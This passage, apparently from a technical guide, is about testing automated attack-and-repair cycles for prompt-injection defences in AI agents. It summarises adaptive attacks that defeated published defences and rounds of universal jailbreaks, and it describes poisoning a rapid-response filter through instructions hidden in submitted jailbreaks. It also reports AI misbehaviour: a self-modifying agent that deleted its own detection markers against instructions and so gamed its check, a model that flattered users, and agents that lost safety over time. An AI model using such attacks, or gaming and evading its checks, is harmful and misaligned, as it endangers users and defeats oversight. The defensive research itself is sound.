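But attempts may not be independent, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. It would be lower if the failures cluster. For example, if every attack worked in one scenario out of 2,000 and none worked in the others, 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would have only a 0.05 per cent chance of any success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic that show some clustering. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per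 cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred.

The true figure would be higher if the attacker learned from its failures. In an OpenAI test, an attacker model given the same number of attempts in two setups succeeded on more test cases when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time. A developer who needs to know what 1,000 attempts can achieve should therefore give an attacker 1,000 attempts at each scenario and count the scenarios it breaks.

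### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The best-known evidence for the fourth test comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack method for each defence, tailored it to that defence and gave it a lot of computing power. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

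| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added prompts | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Retraining on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
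| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced a test similar to the one in its original paper. Comparing them with the results for fixed attacks is much more informative. Against MetaSecAlign, for instance, a standard set of fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent, while the adaptive attack reached 96 per cent in the same kind of environment.

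More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. In the subset of scenarios that the automated search also attempted, people succeeded in all of them and the search in 69 per cent. Hundreds of people could attempt each challenge, so this doesn't show that a single expert would beat the search. But a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses that people found in those scenarios.

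Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded the resources an attack requires, so a defence that failed their test may still be worth having. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, for example. They argue that surviving a test never proves a defence robust, so testers should try as hard as they can to break it.

### What later tests add

By late 2026, the best models resisted most of the attacks that had worked a year earlier. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tested whether a stronger attacker could still succeed. Sixteen agents worked together on each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after 320. If the risk per attempt had stayed constant, it would have withstood about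 74. The larger drop, to 66, may mean that the agents were learning, though chance could explain some of it.

The agents in that test also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Three older Gemini models, used as attackers against the same agents, broke none of the 100 scenarios in 150 attempts. A developer who tested only with those attackers would have recorded a perfect score for the target.

An attacker also does better if it can carry what it learns from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues had Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting without any stored strategies. Flash resisted in 35 scenarios when Argon could save nothing, and in only 5 when it could save strategies that had worked. Most of the reported tests used a fixed set of stored strategies, so even the figure of 66 for Argon may be too favourable.

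However, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models. They also aimed their attacks at harmless actions, such as recording a false blood pressure reading, and a model might be more likely to resist an attempt to steal a document. Their results are therefore better evidence of how well the models ignore planted instructions than of the risk to a complete product.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't necessarily show that a patch works. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence that its developers tried to attack with PISmith. The attacker received a reward of zero for most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't claim adaptive robustness from these runs, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A tester can guard against misreading a failed attack by first running the attacker on the unpatched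 assistant. If it can't break that version either, its failure on the patched one is very weak evidence that the patch works.

The two versions also need to be tested on the same scenarios. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences, but uses 420 cases for the fixed attacks and a subset of 40 vulnerable cases for the adaptive ones. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the choice of cases.

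Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. An ordinary software check that inspected each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But software can look for a known secret far more easily than it can recognise a misleading summary.

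Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action against fixed rules, as the attachment rule would. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The adapted attack did worse than the ordinary ones, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point, from a small model and a single handwritten attack template. The attachment rule looks more promising than another filter, but it still needs its own adaptive test.

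### Whether the patch stopped the attack

When a patched product withstands an attack, the patch may not be the reason. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena that can show whether it was. Any attacker can face any defender over a shared target model, and neither side has to reveal its code or weights. The attacker sends a prompt, which the defender may block or rewrite, and the defender may also filter the target's reply.

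If the defender blocks a prompt, the target still answers it, and a judge scores the answer, which is not sent to the attacker. The score shows whether the defender caught a dangerous attack or a weak one that would have failed anyway. The target also holds invented secrets, such as account numbers, so the judge can check whether the target leaked one of them or made up something plausible.

Shen and colleagues report two rates:

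defence rate = rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing ÷ all rounds
attributed defence rate = rounds in which the defender blocked or filtered the attack ÷ all rounds

In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal filter had a defence rate of 100 per cent and an attributed rate of zero, because the target had refused all 30 attacks by itself. A developer who saw only the defence rate might have adopted a filter that had stopped none of the attacks.

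The choice of target made a large difference. With the weakest filter, the attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against a small Mistral model and in none against another target, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shen and colleagues had not recorded which models served as targets and inferred them from request logs. A stronger filter stopped all 30 attacks on the small model. The developer therefore needs a target that fails often enough without a filter to measure what the filter contributes.

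Shen and colleagues also ran one pairing three times, and the attacker succeeded in 20 per cent of rounds, then none, then 20 per cent again. If each round had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, about one in 800 runs of 30 rounds would have no successes. The rounds were probably not independent, since the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds and one early success could shape the rest of the run. So it is better to repeat whole runs than to add rounds to a single run.

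For the email assistant, the tester should run the same attacks with the attachment rule switched on and off. The log should record whether the rule blocked the attachment or the assistant ignored the planted email on its own. The tester should also record partial successes, as Shen and colleagues do. An attack might fail to obtain the document but still get the assistant to reveal the names in the user's address book.

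### A cycle run by people

People can run the same sequence of attack, repair and retest. From May to August 2025, the UK's AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the teams met about once a week while the company prepared ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5 for release. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different harmful requests.

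AISI's experts had much more access than an outside attacker. They could test models with some protections removed and unreleased versions of the safeguards, and could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. They could also have individual safeguards switched off so that they could examine the others. OpenAI disabled its system for banning accounts, which would otherwise have interrupted the work.

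AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its filters. Some faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. AISI found these by testing the whole product, and a test of the model alone could easily have missed them.

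The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found faults that depended on how parts of a product worked together. It discovered two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that seemed impossible to exploit at first. When CAISI combined them with an attack on the model, the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

By the end of the work on biological misuse, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's account does not include attack success rates or false refusal rates for the start or end of the work.

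The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT‑5.6 in every round before launch. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks reported to it, but this was not enough, since each new round produced another jailbreak.

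When every system eventually fails, evaluators can also measure progress by how long an expert team takes to break one. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

### Damage to legitimate work

The fifth test uses legitimate requests that look like the attack. For example, a landlord might email to ask for a signed lease, and the user might tell the assistant to send her what she asked for. The attachment rule would block the lease because the landlord's address came from an incoming email.

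Requests like the landlord's are rare in ordinary traffic. If they make up 1 per cent of it and the rule blocks them all, the overall false refusal rate rises by only about one percentage point. A general test with 300 requests would usually miss that increase, but a test with a few dozen requests like the landlord's would reveal the problem.

The choice of general capability test depends on what the patch changes. Retraining changes the weights, which can affect anything the model does, so it requires a broad test with a larger sample than Chen and colleagues used in their capability gate. The attachment rule does not change the weights, so a better test is to give the assistant whole tasks and count how many it finishes.

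Finally, the tester reruns the attacks that earlier patches stopped and checks whether false refusals have built up. Suppose the false refusal rate starts at 1.0 per cent and each patch raises it by 0.2 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent would take about 43,000 requests per version, so each patch would probably pass if it were compared only with the previous version. After five patches the rate would be 2 per cent, and about 2,300 requests per version would be enough to detect the change from the original. The developer should therefore keep an old version as a fixed reference and compare every new patch with it.

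### A completed test sheet

The developer sets the limits on this sheet before the tests begin. The results are invented.

| Test of the attachment rule | Trials on each version | Pass if | Without the patch | With the patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 40 reruns | None works | 12 work | 0 work | Pass |
| Variants | 300 new emails | None works | 84 work | 0 work | Pass |
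| Held-out classes | 300 emails, three techniques | At most 6 work | 66 work | 4 work | Pass |
| Fresh adaptive attack | 100 scenarios, 150 attempts each | At most 10 scenarios broken | 92 broken | 6 broken | Pass |
| Requests close to the attack | 500 genuine requests to send a document to a new contact | At most 10 refused | 6 refused | 190 refused | **Fail** |
| General capability | 1,500 everyday tasks | 95% upper bound on the loss is below 3 points | 1,350 completed | 1,341 completed (upper bound 2.4 points) | Pass |
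| Attacks stopped by earlier patches | 400 stored attacks | At most 4 work | 3 work | 3 work | Pass |
| Refusals since January | 2,300 ordinary requests | At most 46 refused | 21 refused (January's version) | 34 refused | Pass |
| **Decision** | | **Every test passes** | | | **Send back** |

The repair agent receives the 190 refused requests and might change the rule so that the assistant asks the user to confirm the address instead of blocking the attachment. The new version would have to go through the attack tests again, this time with simulated users who sometimes confirm without reading.

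## What goes wrong when the cycle changes safeguards unreviewed

The attachment rule went back for repair because it exceeded a limit someone had set on false refusals. If the cycle instead adopts every patch that scores well enough, and nobody reads the results, several kinds of failure can get through. The evidence is much stronger for some of these failures than for others.

| Failure | Observed so far | Only argued so far |
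|---|---|---|
| The cycle keeps lucky patches | Inflated scores in loops that rewrite a model's instructions | Weak safeguards adopted in a real product for this reason |
| Small losses accumulate | Loss of overlapping safeguards in two simulated environments | A steady loss over dozens of patches |
| Safety declines where nobody measures it | Fewer refusals in agents that learn from their own work | The same decline in a cycle that rewards resistance to attacks |
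| A patch removes the check | One case in a self-modifying coding agent | The same in a cycle that protects a product |
| The models share blind spots | Similar errors by different models on standard tests | A class of attack that attacker, judge and repair agent all miss |
| Outsiders poison the feedback | Corrupted filters in a laboratory | The same attack on a filter in use |

None of the experiments below ran a complete attack-and-repair cycle on a product with real users, so they show how each failure can happen but not how often.

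### The best of many useless patches

Suppose a repair agent proposes 150 patches that have no effect. The test measures each patch with a standard error of 2 points, so the results scatter around zero, and the cycle keeps the patch with the highest score. On average, that patch looks about 5 points better than no patch:

expected lead = standard error × average maximum of 150 standard normal draws
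= 2 × 2.65 ≈ 5.3 points

With four patches the lead would be 2.1 points, and with 16 it would be 3.5. The cycle can also adopt harmful patches this way. If every patch made the assistant 3 points worse, the best of the 150 would still look about 2 points better. Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, so a search of this size is realistic.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages or solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 examples that the loop never used.

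When the loop used the same 16 examples each time to choose among versions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused examples. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the scores of loops with 16 examples rose by 12.5 points while their accuracy on unused examples fell by 0.6 points. Most changes after the first rewrite were harmful, and 4 to 39 per cent of later versions, depending on the setting, improved on the one they would have replaced.

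GEPA, a program for improving prompts, had the same problem. Hu and Tang started it from its best earlier result and had it select prompts using 16 examples. The reported gains were 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Making the cycle stricter about which patches it adopts may not be enough. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules, including a significance test, and none did better over a whole run than keeping whichever version scored higher. One possible reason is that a version that scores well by luck sets too high a standard for later versions tested on the same examples, so the loop rejects real improvements too. The results fit this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

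The cycle's own scores are inflated compared with scores on unused cases. In Hu and Tang's loops, testing the first and current versions on 64 unused examples removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is small enough to expose a false gain of 25 points, but not one of 3. These loops rewrote instructions for ordinary tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to safeguards, but the statistical effect does, because it depends only on choosing the best of several noisy results.

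### Losses too small to notice

Now suppose that the cycle adopts twenty patches, and each one is allowed to cost the assistant 1 per cent of its remaining ability:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

The assistant keeps 82 per cent of its original ability, although every patch passed. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same calculation for safety and finds that losing 1 per cent in each of 50 rounds adds up to a loss of about 40 per cent. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, and real patches vary, so some may undo the damage of others. But such losses can build up unnoticed, just as false refusals can, and the same comparison with a fixed old version would reveal them.

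Such a comparison can miss a less obvious kind of accumulation. Suppose the email assistant has a filter for planted instructions and a warning about them in its prompt. The current model follows the warning so reliably that the filter adds no measured protection, and the filter blocks some legitimate mail. A patch that removes the filter therefore looks like a pure improvement. A few months later, the developer switches to a cheaper model that often ignores the warning, and no filter remains to catch the attacks.

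*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) calls this loss of overlapping safeguards masked erosion. In one of the paper's simulated environments, an agent kept notes containing several people's login details. Four written safeguards discouraged it from using the wrong person's login details. For example, one labelled each note with its owner, and another told the agent to check the account after logging in. The researchers measured the harm under all 16 combinations of safeguards. They then ran 411 loops, most of which proposed deleting one safeguard per round and used an acceptance rule to decide whether to delete it.

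A rule based only on completed tasks left the agent unprotected in five of six loops, and four of those five had no safeguards left. The final versions completed 35.8 per cent of fresh tasks, compared with 40.0 per cent for the original, so the apparent gains from deleting safeguards were mostly noise.

Checking for harm as well worked better, but it didn't preserve the overlap between safeguards. In another group of six loops, each candidate had to pass 120 runs designed to reveal harm. None of these loops left the agent unprotected, but in five of them one more deletion could have done so. In a loop with a smaller harm check, the final version misused login details in 2.5 per cent of runs with the original model and 57.5 per cent with a weaker one.

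A larger test can make the problem worse. Deleting a safeguard that slows the agent down raises the number of completed tasks, and a larger test detects that gain more reliably. In the second environment, where the agent cleaned up stored data, So and colleagues required the gain to be statistically significant. All six loops kept their protection with 20 tasks per test, but all six lost it with 40, even though the protection slowed the agent by the same amount. The large samples recommended for finding damage therefore don't help if the decision is based only on the benefit of removing a safeguard.

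So and colleagues planted most of the deletions to see how the acceptance rules would respond, and they do not estimate how often this happens in practice. The harm after a change of model was also mostly limited to weaker models, and the difference was small with two stronger ones. But GEPA, which makes its own edits, produced a similar result in a small trial. It kept all the rules about login details word for word but rewrote the template for the notes to include an instruction to log in with those details. Two of the three final versions then misused login details under a weaker model, in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

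A tester can check whether safeguards still overlap by switching off each one in turn and repeating the attacks. If attacks start to succeed when a single safeguard is off, no other safeguard was stopping them.

### Safety lost while pursuing something else

The cycle can also weaken protections that nobody thought to test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by retraining, remembering past work, making tools or reorganising their workflows. They call harmful changes that arise from this process without an attacker "misevolution".

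One coding agent, built on a large Qwen model, spent three rounds fixing software and saving useful strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. Afterwards, with the same weights but the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the attack success rate, measured by request, rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

In another experiment, a program searched for the best way to organise coding work. The search produced a method that makes three attempts and has a model choose among them. With this method, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, even though the change seems harmless. The model making the choice tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

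How fast safety declined depended on what was changing. When Shao and colleagues retrained models on tasks the models had written themselves, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent that learned from experience behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. It had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. A safety check every 50 rounds could easily miss such a change until many customers had been affected.

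Simple repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, well below the original 99.4 per cent.

The before-and-after differences are large, but they don't prove that a particular update caused a particular failure. *SEABench* (2026), a later set of tests for self-improving agents, makes this criticism of Shao and colleagues' work and tries to trace failures to the updates behind them. Shao and colleagues' agents were also improving at ordinary work, whereas an attack-and-repair cycle rewards safety directly, so the assistant is less likely to lose resistance to the attacks the cycle practises. A cycle that tests only planted emails might still weaken the assistant's refusal to help its own user harass someone, because no score would fall. The only way to notice would be to keep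 testing for harms that the cycle isn't working on.

### A perfect score from a missing check

A patch can also improve the score by disabling the measurement. The clearest example comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025), by a different group from A3's. The paper describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program, but not its underlying model, and tests each new version. In the main experiment, the share of software problems it solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

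In a smaller experiment, the agent had to fix a specific fault. Its model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it had run nothing. To detect these false claims, the researchers had the program add markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output.

One version reached the top score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still make false claims, but the detector found none because the model had no markers to imitate. The best version that actually addressed the fault scored 1.67, so a cycle that adopted the highest-scoring version would have chosen the wrong one.

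The agent may not have been trying to cheat. The researchers had hidden the detection code from it, and a comment in the modified program describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. This makes the case more worrying for automated approval, because a patch that appears to tidy up the code can disable a check. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when they could read the detection code. Deliberate attempts also occur, as the 39 cheating methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment show.

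A sudden perfect score is a reason to check whether a patch has broken the measurement, but this can also happen when the score looks ordinary. A better test is to apply the patch to a version of the email assistant that always sends the letter of resignation. If the judge no longer reports a letter, the patch has broken the measurement.

### When the models make the same mistakes

Suppose the attacker model, the judge and the repair agent each overlook one class of attack in ten. All three will overlook one class in a thousand if their blind spots are independent, but one in ten if their blind spots are identical. The attacker rarely tries attacks in these shared blind spots, the judge doesn't recognise the ones that work, and the repair agent does nothing to prevent them. The measured attack success rate is therefore low, just as it would be if the assistant were safe.

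Models from the same family are more likely to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was higher when the models shared a developer or architecture, and when both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Replacing every model in the cycle with a better one could therefore leave fewer blind spots but make the models more likely to share those that remain.

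Using a judge from a different company reduces the overlap in mistakes but doesn't remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another kind of automated judge, made many of the same mistakes. This was also true of a second vendor's decision model. Some of the shared mistakes may come from ambiguous scoring rules or disagreement among the human raters, which changing the model would not fix.

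Judges can also share a blind spot because they lack the same information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which a judge was given the user's request but not the constraints on the answer. It did nearly as much damage as a judge that was not given the task, and the harm from missing information also appeared with a second family of judges. For the email assistant, two judges from different developers might both approve a reply that broke a company rule because neither had been given the rule.

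These studies measured errors on questions and scoring tasks. We can reasonably infer that the same overlap would hide attacks from a whole cycle, but none of the studies tested this. A developer can check for overlapping errors by giving the judge and the repair agent the same human-labelled logs. If each misjudges 10 per cent of them and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 per cent. If both are wrong on 6 per cent, the second model adds much less protection than it seems to. This test covers only attacks that someone has thought of, so if a person or an outside model finds an attack of a class the cycle has never recorded, it deserves attention.

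### Attacks that teach the filter the wrong lesson

A cycle that learns from real attacks lets attackers influence its training data. Rapid response is especially exposed, because a model turns each new jailbreak into many training examples for the filter. In the *Rapid Poison* experiments, Huang and colleagues submitted working jailbreaks, so that the system would accept them, and hid instructions in them for the model that writes the training examples. As a result, some of the new examples were harmless requests labeled "attack".

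The attack needed very few submissions. The filter's training set had 6,000 examples, half of them harmless requests and half variants of 900 known jailbreaks. By altering 18 of those jailbreaks, an attacker could corrupt up to 1 per cent of the set. Huang and colleagues used the attack for two purposes.

The first aim was to block legitimate use. One corrupted filter blocked 98 per cent of questions about professional law. Another blocked every question written in HTML, the format of web pages, but at most 0.3 per cent of similar questions in other formats. A competitor could use such an attack to make an assistant useless for one group of customers. As with the landlord's request for a lease, refusing a small group's requests would barely change the overall refusal rate, so the attack would be obvious only in rates broken down by subject, format and the names that requests mention.

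The second purpose was to let harmful requests through. The poisoned filter treated an unrelated theme as a sign of safety. It missed 87 per cent of harmful requests that included the theme, compared with 6 per cent for a filter trained on clean data. With another theme, it missed 96 per cent. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal this weakness, because the tester wouldn't know which theme to include.

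The corrupted examples are easier to find. Both attacks put harmless requests among the examples of jailbreaks. If these requests make up 2 per cent of the variants, a random sample of 150 variants has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. A person who reads the sample may well notice a mistake such as an innocent legal question labelled "attack". Without review, the cycle would train the filter on that question and then score the filter on more examples with the same false label.

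Automatic screening catches most but not all poisoned jailbreaks. A model that inspected incoming jailbreaks missed about 10 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues also used MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, to write the variants, and false refusals of the legal questions fell from 98 per cent to zero. But their attack was fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten a MetaSecAlign defence with an adaptive attack.

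These results come from a laboratory test with one main filter, in which the attackers supplied 2 per cent of the jailbreaks. An outsider might find it harder to reach that share on a large product that receives many more attacks. Before publishing the attack, Huang and colleagues told the companies they thought it could affect.

### Two failures in ordinary releases

If a cycle keeps adopting its own patches, people may gradually lose control of the safeguards. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this happens as models, instead of people, shape or authorise more of the updates. The argument is plausible, but it is a warning about future systems and isn't based on a measurement. Two incidents from 2025, neither involving an automated attack-and-repair cycle, show a related problem in companies where people were still responsible for changes.

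After OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh those impressions against the good results. It released the update on the basis of the results and later called this the wrong decision.

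OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, it had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI reached this explanation after the fact and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of each change. Still, the release shows that changes that test well separately can produce a bad result together. An automatic rule based on the same figures would also have released the update, without considering the testers' doubts.

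The second incident involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for the version that answers users on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then raised claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The company reversed the change. VentureBeat reports that it also promised further checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed a February incident on an unauthorised change.

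The explanation comes from xAI itself, but the incident shows that a review process does little to protect users if someone can change the live prompt without going through it. A cycle with permission to edit that prompt could bypass review in the same way, either by mistake or by following an instruction in a patch. Comparing the live prompt with the last approved version every few minutes would reveal such a change, even if the approval records had no entry for it.

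## Deciding which changes a person must approve

Most developers need something between approving every patch and approving none: a rule, written in advance, about which changes wait for a person.

### Four questions about each change

**Does the change loosen or tighten a safeguard?** Loosening can let in attacks that used to fail, and nobody may notice for months, while tightening mostly risks false refusals, which users soon complain about. Many patches do both. For example, a new filter may catch more planted emails overall but miss a few that the old one caught. If stored attacks that used to fail now work, it is safer to treat the patch as loosening.

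Whether a person must approve a change depends partly on whether the developer can undo it. Being able to reverse the consequences matters more than being able to restore the software. For example, an automatic patch to an email filter should only hold suspicious messages, not delete them, because the filter can release held messages the next day.

The developer should consider how many users a change affects in total and how much it affects the worst-hit group. A rule that affects 1 per cent of all mail might block everything a law firm sends.

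**Does it change the checks themselves?** The checks are the judge, the held-out attacks, the logs, the pass thresholds and the approval records. A person has to approve any change to them, whatever the answers to the other three questions, because a fault in the judge distorts the decision on every later patch.

The table applies these questions to the email assistant. Its numbers are suggestions, and a product that makes bank transfers would need stricter ones.

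| Change | Approver | Evidence required | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary hold on emails that match a live attack | Nobody beforehand, if a written authorisation covers it; the on-call engineer checks afterwards | A log of a real harmful action; at most 5 of 1,000 recent legitimate emails held | 12 hours |
| Temporary stricter threshold for a filter | On-call engineer | The same, plus refusal rates by user group | 24 hours |
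| New rule or retrained filter that only tightens | A named safety engineer | The full test sheet; for a filter, a sample of 150 training examples | Review after 90 days |
| Looser threshold, or removal of a rule | The safety engineer and the product's owner | The full test sheet, with the attacks repeated while each overlapping safeguard is off | Review after 30 days |
| New model weights | A release group whose safety member has a veto | The full test sheet, a large capability test and attacks by people outside the team | Next release |
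| Change to the policy on what the product blocks | The product's owner and a legal or policy lead | Written reasons and 100 cases that the new policy would treat differently | Yearly review |
| Change to the judge, held-out attacks or pass thresholds | The head of testing and a second person, neither of whom works on patches | Old and new versions scored on the same human-labelled logs | Next calibration |
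| Change to this table | The executive responsible for the product | A list of past decisions that would have come out differently | Yearly review |

The expiry dates stop an emergency filter from becoming permanent because everyone forgot about it.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

The best argument for automatic adoption is that a known hole stays open while people sleep. Suppose a planted email produces 20 unwanted letters of resignation an hour. The repair agent has a crude filter that would stop them, but it would also block 10 per cent of legitimate requests. At 100,000 requests a day, that is about 417 an hour. The earlier ranking gave the letter a harm of 9. If a blocked request counts as 0.1, then:

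harm prevented = 20 × 9 = 180 an hour
harm caused = 417 × 0.1 ≈ 42 an hour

The filter is worth having even if it has only a 50% chance of working. But if the attack merely put an advertisement in a summary, a harm of 1, the filter would prevent 20 units of harm an hour and cause 42. Whether to act without a person's approval therefore depends on how harmful the attack is, which is another reason to set the harm weights in advance.

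However, an automatic patch reaches everyone within minutes, and so does any error in it. The calculation above also assumes that the developer knows what the filter blocks. If a patch adds a weakness that nobody notices, the developer cannot include the resulting harm in the calculation.

This uncertainty matters most for patches that loosen restrictions. If an annoying rule stays in place until morning, users face a few more hours of refusals, but removing it at once may open a hole that no test has found. Loosening is rarely urgent enough to justify that risk. The main exception is a new filter that has started to block nearly everything. The system can remove it without asking, because doing so only restores a version that a person has already approved.

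Human approval can fail too. People approved the GPT‑4o update that flattered users, and an approver who sees fifty routine patches a day may stop reading them. These are reasons to ask people to approve fewer changes and give them more time for each.

### Approving changes in advance

As a compromise, a person can approve a narrow class of changes in advance. The cycle can then adopt any patch that stays within the stated limits, while other changes must wait for a person's approval. Lawmakers have already tried this with other software that changes after release.

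Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that helps to select job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

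The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts, which transfer quite easily to the email assistant:

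| Part of the plan | Software that reads scans | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on images from a new type of scanner | Hold incoming emails that resemble a confirmed attack |
| Modification protocol | How to collect the images, retrain, test and release | Test on reworded attacks and 1,000 recent legitimate emails, then release for 12 hours |
| Impact assessment | The software may do worse on older scanners | Some legitimate mail will arrive late; nothing gets lost |

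Neither law applies directly to an ordinary email assistant. It isn't a high-risk system under the EU Act, so it has no conformity assessment to amend, and it isn't a medical device. The bigger difference is that a regulator reads the FDA plan, while a company that authorises its own repair agent has no outsider to object that the limits are too loose.

The technical situation is also less favourable, because attackers study a new filter and adjust, whereas patients' scans do not change in response to a software update. Limits that made sense for January's attacks may be wrong by March, so an authorisation needs to expire after a set period, perhaps 90 days. It should also list events that end it early, which for the email assistant might be a new base model, a new tool or a confirmed error by the judge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a comparable practice for whole models.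 When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold.

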